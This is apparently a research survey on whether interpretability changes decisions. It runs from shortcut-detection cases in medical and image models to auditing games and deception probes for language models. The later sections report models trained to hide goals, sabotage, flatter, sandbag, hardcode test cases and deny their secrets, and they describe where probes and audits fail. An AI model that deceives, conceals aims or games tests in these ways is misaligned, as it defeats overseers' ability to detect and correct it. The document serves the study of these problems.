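The evidence for the decision comes mainly from Caruana's accounts, written about twenty years later. The 1997 report calls the network's black-box nature a weakness, because it made the network hard to inspect and to correct with medical knowledge. But the 2005 report, which Caruana co-wrote, argues for using the most accurate model available. It estimates that following the network's advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States, and it names the lack of suitable electronic health records as a practical obstacle. So the network may not have been close to being used on patients, although Caruana and colleagues call it a strong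 candidate for a clinical trial.

### How an additive model displays an effect

The readable model of 2015 is a generalised additive model, which gives each finding its own separate contribution to the risk:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's risk of death, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of findings. The left side is the log odds, a scale on which contributions can be added. Logistic regression has the same form, but without the pairs and with straight lines instead of curves. The pneumonia model has 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and people can view each one as a graph or a coloured grid.

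A typical patient has a baseline risk of about 10%, which corresponds to a score of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 to the score, which raises the risk to about 14%. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.27, which lowers the baseline risk to 8%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds 1, which raises the baseline risk to 23%. The graph for asthma has only two positions, yes and no, and the score for "yes" is below zero. A doctor can see immediately from the graph that the model treats asthma as protective.

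Each term averages zero over the training patients, so researchers can delete the asthma graph without biasing the predictions overall. They can also redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for making such edits and uses the asthma term as an example. Whether the asthma effect is a reason to repair or reject the model depends on what people want to use the model for. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting its costs should leave the effect in, because it makes the forecasts more accurate for patients who receive the usual care.

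The additive model was readable without being less accurate. It scored 0.857 on the hospital patients, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable methods. Its strangely shaped graph for heart rate also led the researchers to an oddity in the data. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because the database had stored both normal and missing values as zero.

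The graphs show only associations, and people have to work out the causes. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) states as fact that asthmatics died less often because they received more aggressive treatment. A later magazine version of the essay says "presumably", which is fairer, since the explanation rests on the doctors' judgement. In Lipton's view, using the model would invalidate it, because once doctors relied on its predictions, asthmatics would receive less care and the old pattern would no longer hold.

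### Whether a cheaper check would have found the asthma pattern

For the decision test, the choice still open was which model to take into a clinical trial. By Caruana's account, the neural network would have been a leading choice if the asthma rule had not been found. The remaining question is whether a method that took less work could have led to the same decision.

Ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed the danger, because intensive care had protected the asthmatics in the test data too. Testing on patients from a second hospital would not have helped if that hospital treated asthmatics the same way. The test results in the 2005 study looked reassuring. The network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, and only 5 of them (1.3%) had a dire outcome, compared with 1.8% of the 280 patients whom doctors had actually treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in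 hospital, and the researchers had to assume that they would have done equally well at home.

The researchers could, however, easily have tested the network as a black box, by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and seeing whether the estimated risk went down. They could even have done this for all 46 findings in turn. This might have missed patterns that depended on several findings at once, but it would probably have caught the asthma pattern. The readable rule was useful mainly because it prompted a question nobody had thought to ask. The case is strong evidence that understanding can change a decision, but weaker evidence that nothing simpler would have worked.

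### Shortcuts in photographs and X-rays

An image classifier has no list of findings to read, only pixels. Researchers therefore use attribution methods, which give every pixel a share of the credit for the model's answer and display the shares as a heat map. One of these, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output f(x) and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the whole:

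Σ Rₚ = f(x)

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied this method to two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner.) Both classifiers were good at recognising horses. The heat maps for one, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The heat maps for the other, an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the bottom left corner of certain pictures. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner, which nobody had noticed even though the dataset dated from 2007.

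The researchers then checked the heat maps by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's confidence fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, so the team also wrote a program that groups those with similar patterns. Using it, they found a shortcut in the neural network as well. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of their photographs, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that extended the sky. People had already looked through heat maps for all 20 classes of object without spotting this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

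These were benchmark models, and the paper doesn't report that anyone withdrew or delayed a product because of the tag. Testing the Fisher vector classifier on new photographs without tags would probably have shown that it was bad at recognizing horses, but not why. In another of the paper's examples, watching the model was nearly enough. A network that played a pinball video game had stopped using the flippers and was scoring endlessly by nudging the table. The heat maps drew attention to this, but the researchers understood it by watching the games.

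During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of studies presented models that seemed to detect the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated whether such models had learned anything about the disease. They suspected a flaw in the data, because researchers had often taken all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A model could score well just by recognising which collection an image came from.

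The team built models the same way as the published ones and tested them on X-rays held back from the original data and on X-rays from elsewhere, which stood in for a new hospital. Performance stayed high on the original data, but accuracy fell by half on the outside data, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). Models trained on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region, also did worse on outside X-rays, although people had expected that data to be less prone to the problem. Heat maps and other explanation methods then highlighted text markers, the patient's position, the corners of the image, and the letters radiographers use to mark left and right.

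The order of events matters for the third question of the decision test. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that the researchers saw performance drop on new data before they looked for the shortcuts. So testing at a second hospital was enough to show that the models were unfit for use. The explanations showed why the models failed, which is useful to whoever has to collect better data. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, also recommends using explanations to audit models, because a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and its problems may become clear only over many.

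The finding probably did not change any release decision. Alex DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", since doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test and hospitals were wary of liability. At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

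### Whether heat maps show what a model has learned

The horse photographs became a standard example of what attribution can do. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested the claim behind it with a controlled experiment. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the answer. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it was no clue at all. The remaining version had no watermarks. The researchers trained networks on each version and tested them on all three, with these AUROC scores:

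| Training data | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data had learned the shortcut, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a clue. If heat maps show what a model has learned, the watermark should stand out much more in these networks' maps than in the others'.

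The heat maps did not reliably show whether a network had learned to use the watermark. Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings that had exposed the horse tag. For each test image, they measured how much credit the watermarked area received relative to the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The heat maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on images without one, and they looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter that doesn't use a model at all.

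So a heat map that highlights a tag is poor evidence that the model relies on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion still holds because they also cut out the tag and pasted it onto a car. These interventions give causal evidence separate from the heat maps. Their heat maps also differed between the two classifiers, which is hard to explain by edges alone. The COVID-19 study is more open to this objection, because printed letters on an X-ray have the kind of sharp edges these methods highlight. The drop in accuracy on outside data does not depend on any heat map, but the list of shortcuts partly does. Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes of this kind.

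The paper's table also shows an easier way to detect the problem. Once someone suspects the watermark, testing the model on images where it no longer predicts the label immediately reveals the dependence.

### Explanations in front of users

The doctors on the pneumonia project had one odd rule to consider and could discuss it in a meeting. Someone who uses a model at work instead gets an explanation with each prediction and has to divide their attention between it and everything else on the screen. The classic experiments on whether such explanations help are from the early 2020s and used much simpler models than today's, so they are best read as history. But unlike the pneumonia case, they include a comparison with people who made the same decisions without the explanations.

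*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total, who estimated apartment prices with the help of a model's prediction. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants could see how it weighted each feature, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. The models behaved identically, so any difference in the participants' estimates came from the presentation.

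People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict than people who did not, but they did not follow its advice more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its errors when it badly mispriced unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

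Here, transparency did change people's decisions, but for the worse. This is compatible with the pneumonia case because the circumstances differed. The participants here were not property experts, and the weights showed them how the model worked in general but not when to distrust it. In the pneumonia case, the asthma rule conflicted with something doctors already knew, and the researchers found it while they were still choosing a model, when they had time to investigate and no patient was waiting.

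Even a reviewer with plenty of time may not find a shortcut that nobody has suggested. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial clues in image data and trained models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the clue to someone who did not know what it was: heat maps, scores for how much a model depends on a given concept, and rankings of the training examples that mattered most to a prediction.

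The explanations were ineffective at this, especially when the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. That makes sense for heat maps, since a blur has no edges and no particular location to highlight. The heat maps also sometimes indicated a planted clue in models that did not rely on it, the same kind of false alarm that Clark and colleagues later measured. The horse tag was therefore a favourable case, because it was small, visible, always in a similar place, and easy to recognise as irrelevant once someone looked.

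Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may show that a model used a certain part of the lung, but it doesn't show whether the model found a sign of disease there or something irrelevant. They recommend thorough validation on data from inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, and they warn against requiring explanations for every model in clinical use.

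The COVID-19 models support Ghassemi and colleagues' position, since outside data exposed the failure before anyone had explained it. The pneumonia network is a harder case for them, because hospitals everywhere may give asthmatics extra care, and validation on their records would then miss the mistake. A trial in which only some doctors used the model, as Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997, could eventually have detected the harm, but only after some patients had been harmed. However, Ghassemi and colleagues mainly criticize explanations that a doctor sees next to a single patient's result. The asthma rule described a model's behaviour across all patients, and developers used it to choose between models.

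Companies seem to have used explanations mostly in that second way. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Most of the explanation tools in use were for machine learning engineers debugging their own models, and few were for the people affected by the models' decisions. That makes sense given the later experiments, since engineers can follow up a suspicious explanation by changing the input or retraining the model. But engineers who are debugging usually fix the problems they find, so the interviews are mainly evidence that explanations are used to fix models. They don't show how often an explanation led a company to hold back a model it would otherwise have released.

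## Experiments on detecting deception in models with a known secret

Adebayo and colleagues could tell that their explanations had failed because they had planted the shortcuts themselves. Researchers who study deception use the same method in what they call auditing games. One group trains a model organism to have a hidden aim or tell a particular lie. Investigators who don't know the secret then examine the model and report what they find.

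Because the organisers know the model's secret, they can count how often investigators find it, which nobody can do in an audit of a real model. They can also compare investigators with and without a particular tool. No real release depends on the result, so these experiments can show that a tool changed an investigator's conclusion, but not that it changed a release decision.

A game also needs some benign models, or an investigator who accuses every model will get a perfect score. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the benign models. But five models is a small sample, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were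 doing.

### The game with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a secret aim of exploiting flaws in reward models. A reward model is a second model that scores replies during training in place of human raters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe the two stages of training that gave it its aim. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. The other five were left out of this second stage as a check.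 The model exploited biases that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attacks through conversation and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed to find the objective.

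The successful teams had access to both the model's internals and the documents, while the fourth team had neither. A comparison of four teams can't separate these two advantages, so their success may be due to white-box methods or simply to someone finding the documents.

### Internals or training data

People can play a particular game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and there are too few experts for a large sample. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes using AI agents to investigate instead. Researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same point and vary only the tools. An agent with conversation, data search and interpretability tools solved the Marks game 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many such agents solved it 42% of the time. Anthropic found that the interpretability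 tools and the data search were both key to winning, but warns that it had developed the agent on the same game it used for testing.

The interpretability tools also depended on the data. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE may have been little more than a complicated search engine for incriminating data.

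They therefore repeated the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic data without the Oxford documents. The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original paper. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented flaws in reward models, rather than only spot the chocolate.

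Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the NLA over the reply. The NLA's output described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

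This is the clearest case in these games of internals contributing something that neither conversation nor data supplied. It needs a few qualifications:

- The NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had absorbed the Oxford documents indirectly. Its text may owe something to its own memory as well as to the activation it was reading. An auditor of a real model would build an NLA in the same way, so this matters more for claims about mechanism than for the audit.
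- The choice of layer mattered. NLAs trained about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.
- The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, because they thought the earlier rules had given too little. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that they had graded by hand.

A 13% success rate can still be useful if agents are cheap enough to run many times. If runs were independent, ten of them would produce at least one correct report 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), compared with at most 26% for agents that succeed less than 3% of the time. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

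Data search worked better when the agents looked in the right place. Agents that could search only the early training data, where the Oxford documents were, often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. The NLA didn't help these agents and was almost a distraction. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem had started in the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA helped those agents.

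So for this model, a text search was easier and better, provided that investigators had the data and guessed where to look. Anthropic points out that the data behind a real misaligned aim might be extremely rare, or that no particular data might be responsible, and in either case a search would find little.

### Comparing tools across many models

A test on a single model organism can favour one tool by accident, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations on AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some models through example conversations and to others through documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method had the model imitate replies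 that kept the secret, and the harsher one also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always talk to the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and won if any was right, which is a generous rule. It played 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Some of the extra tools were black-box methods that exploit the way chat models process text. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. Training against confession mostly affects what a model writes as the assistant, so these methods may get around it. Each method had a plain version and an assisted version,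 in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three, plain | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

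White-box tools helped only on some models. The researchers tested SAEs, activation oracles, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens shows which words a model would predict from the activations in a middle layer. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. After the harsher secrecy training, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points. The assisted black-box tools did better even on the models where white-box tools helped most.

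The results for one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, show how misleading a comparison with a weak baseline can be. On the easiest models, ordinary conversation revealed the behaviour in 1 run out of 16. Adding an SAE raised this to 8, because its features pointed to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those subjects. This was a large improvement over conversation alone, but activation oracles reached 14, and assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each reached 15.

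In another case, no white-box tool helped. Some models gave only positive feedback to users who appeared to be Anthropic researchers. With assisted user sampling, the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. These messages led the agent to compare how the models treated people from different laboratories. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder secrecy training.

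Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator. Agents with access to plain text completion never used it in two-thirds of runs. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and agents wasted effort on these false leads. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the test cases, an SAE found features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have done better, and the researchers expect that this gap between producing evidence and helping the investigator may narrow.

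Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues reached a similar ranking with simpler secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained some models to give hints about a secret word, some to obey an encoded instruction, and some to act as though they knew the user's gender. All the models denied knowing the secret when asked. A smaller model then tried to guess it. With black-box attacks that started the trained model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", the smaller model guessed the instruction and the gender over 90% of the time. The logit lens and SAEs also helped, but less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word when the questions were direct.

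The researchers attribute the weakness of the white-box tools here to how a model refuses. A model can decline to state the user's gender without drawing on that information, so the secret may be absent from its activations at that moment. The tools did better on ordinary requests that required the model to use its secret. An auditor's choice of prompt therefore matters as much with a white-box tool as it does in conversation.

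Questioning also fails on some models. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Across these studies, white-box tools fairly often beat ordinary conversation but seldom beat the best black-box attack. The NLA result is the main exception, but its comparison did not include the assisted attacks that performed best in *AuditBench*.

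### A deception probe, step by step

An investigator in an auditing game can spend hours on one model. A probe scores each reply quickly, so it is better suited to checking large numbers of conversations. Companies already use probes this way to detect misuse.

Early hopes for deception probes came from "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared. In a follow-up the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes from yes and no answers to simple questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous. These probes separated triggered from untriggered behaviour almost perfectly. But a model trained to react to a phrase may not be deceiving anyone in a meaningful sense, and the probes may have worked so well because the trigger was so easy to detect inside the model.

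Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues next tested probes on a model that had to choose to deceive, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe how it works.

The training data consist of short factual statements. Each appears once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The researchers cut off the last five words of each statement and record the activations for the last five remaining tokens, at a single layer. Because the statement's text is the same in both versions, the probe has to find a direction w that reflects the difference in instructions.

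To score a new reply, the probe averages over its T tokens, leaving out any written reasoning:

s = (1/T) Σₜ w·hₜ

It raises an alarm if s is above a threshold τ. The researchers set τ so that only 1% of ordinary replies from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, trigger an alarm.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tried the probe on scenarios unlike its training data. In one, a model acting as a stock trader uses an illegal tip and lies to its manager about it. In others, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, or deliberately underperforms on a test. They reported that the probe caught about 95% or more of deceptive replies at the 1% false-alarm setting.

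When Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, they could match the published figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the probe judges a reply by the average score of its tokens. After they corrected this, the detection rate on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction must have raised the threshold, since the detection rate fell, so the original probe would have raised false alarms on more than 1% of ordinary replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change such as using a different layer could greatly alter how much the probe caught.

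Even if the false-alarm rate is really 1%, most alarms could be false when deception is rare. Suppose that 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 replies, a probe that catches 73.2% of deceptive ones would correctly flag about 73 and wrongly flag about 999, so only 7% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 96%, that share would rise only to 9%. The 1% rate is for replies to everyday requests, and an honest reply about insider trading or lying may be more likely to set off the probe than a reply to a request for a recipe.

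Probes have also done poorly in other tests on unfamiliar data. In a lie-detection contest described in EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, each of five linear probes rated lies as more honest than the truth on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

### Whether the model is lying at all

All these scores depend on researchers having labelled the lies correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often can't do this. Safety researchers worry about strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. Clear examples are scarce, and the examples usually used instead may not be strategic deception.

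Some deceptive behaviours are closer to reflexes. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it wants to play may not be thinking about what its owner believes, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will think. Training can produce either kind of behaviour in a model, and researchers can't tell which it is from a few transcripts. They have to change what the model knows about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes in a sensible way.

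In other examples, the model may be writing fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a US Secret Service agent guarding classified documents and has a reason to mislead the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its ramrod-straight posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. The insider-trading scenario has the same weakness, since its prompt instructs the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha.

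A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. A detector that labeled its answers honest might be right, but the benchmark would count that as an error.

Researchers can avoid some of this by using only cases where the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. But a probe that does well on those cases may be detecting only the open admission, which is the weakness Google DeepMind's team warned about. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has a related problem. Its two sets of training examples differ only in the instruction, so a direction that represents being told to deceive would separate them just as well as one that represents deceiving.

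Cooney and colleagues tried to build a fairer test. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Llama 3.3 70B, the most common starting point, made false confessions even before it was trained to hide something. When asked about four of the *AuditBench* behaviours, it claimed to have them 17.5 to 20% of the time.

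The researchers then trained 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine form "allée". When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does, then denies it in its answer. To check that such beliefs were more than habits, the researchers tested the gender and maths organisms on situations outside their training. The gender models built from the newer Qwen model acted on their belief in 78% of these situations, compared with 60% for those built from the older one.

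They compared four detectors on lies that a prompt had requested and on lies that training had instilled. Two of the detectors read the model's activations. One is the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the other is a new probe applied as the model answers the question "did you lie?" The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the fourth is a separate language model that reads the chain of thought. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

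| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Judge reading the chain of thought | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe was hardly better than guessing on trained lies. Its threshold was part of the problem, because its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe did just as badly when a prompt told an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, so it seems unable to handle that kind of lie, whether it is trained or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same prompted secret, which suggests that the training made that probe perform worse.

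The judge's win is less impressive than it looks because the researchers kept only training examples in which the model wrote its secret belief into its reasoning. This more or less guaranteed that a judge reading that reasoning would do well. The problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires first detecting what it really believes. Any planted lie that researchers can confirm is therefore one that some method can already detect.

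### From planted secrets to natural ones

An aim that arose by accident during training may look quite different inside a model from one that researchers put there. Sheshadri and colleagues, citing Minder and colleagues, note that training on one narrow subject changes a small, easily readable part of a model's representations. An accidental aim might be spread more widely and harder to find.

In an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples of the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box tools look unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. For the final version, they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

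The bias may sometimes work against white-box tools. Researchers usually train a model organism to hide one thing from one kind of question, and attacks such as prefilling exploit the gaps in that training. A capable model that kept a secret to further its own goal might leave fewer gaps. It might also have to represent that goal across many situations, which would give a tool that reads activations more chances to detect it.

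Planted secrets are therefore most useful for exposing weak tools. If a probe can't detect a simple lie that researchers trained into a model with a small set of examples, a developer has little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a new model. A tool that succeeds can find one kind of secret, and its success rate applies only to that kind. Results deserve more weight when they hold across several training methods, which the advantage of white-box tools in *AuditBench* did not.

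Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors that require different amounts of evidence. The stronger hope is that detectors will support statements such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a harmful goal", which a developer might use to justify a release. They consider this well out of reach. The weaker hope, which they still find plausible, is that a detector will help auditors decide what to look at, even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than specifically to lying. The objection from Smith and colleagues largely does not apply to this use, because an auditor who reads a flagged transcript can judge the behaviour without determining what the model believed.

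Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because it can check only what a model asserts. A model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false, as a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog points out.

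## Tests of whether internals predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Developers want to know what a model is concealing now, but they also have to judge how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. This can be difficult even if the model has nothing to conceal, because two different rules may have given the same answers on every test so far.

Suppose a model reads a string of brackets and decides whether it is balanced. It could count the brackets and accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing ones, or it could check that they are properly nested. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts the string if

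o(n) = c(n)

and the nesting rule also requires

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(((". They give different results for ")(", which has one bracket of each kind but starts with a closing one, so o(1) = 0 and c(1) = 1. If the training data contain only strings for which the rules give the same result, a model can score 100% with either. Testing it on more strings of the same kind can't show which rule it learned, just as testing on more X-rays from the original hospitals could not expose the COVID-19 shortcuts.

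### Guessing a model's rule from its attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, 2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on this ambiguous task. The models had one to three layers and differed in a few training settings and random starting points. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were incorrectly nested. Sixty-six models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and only three rejected every string.

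On unfamiliar strings, eighteen of the one-layer models accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, a rule that nobody had designed into the data. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the unbalanced ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on.

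Li and colleagues looked at a model's attention heads to predict which rule it would follow. An attention head is a component that gives each earlier token a weight and draws information from those tokens. At the end of a string, where the model gives its answer, some heads sorted the brackets by nesting. They gave more weight to every position where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones than to any other position, or did the reverse. The researchers predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule if at least one of its heads did this on 80% or more of the relevant familiar strings.

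Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the badly nested strings. The method identified only 68% of the models that followed the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues scored several predictors by AUROC. Predictions from the attention heads scored 0.85, and a simpler predictor that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) scored 0.95. But on a combination of depth and weight decay it had not seen before, the simpler predictor fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the attention heads still scored 0.73. The internals were therefore most useful for models trained in a new way, as most new models from a leading developer are.

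The result was weaker on a second task, in which 79 larger models turned English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb writes "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while a model that follows the structure of the sentence moves the main verb's auxiliary, "does". Of the models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% followed the structural rule, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the 79 models followed the structural rule, so predicting from the head was only modestly better than always guessing that rule.

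The idea of finding a model's rule without first seeing it fail is a few years older. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared the weights of text classifiers that had similar test scores. They found clusters of models whose weights could be blended without losing accuracy. Models in different clusters tended to use different shortcuts on unfamiliar text.

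### Whether prediction requires a cause

Li and colleagues also checked whether the bracket heads caused the behaviour they predicted. They used ablation, disabling a component to see what changes. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols, which erases any pattern. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average.

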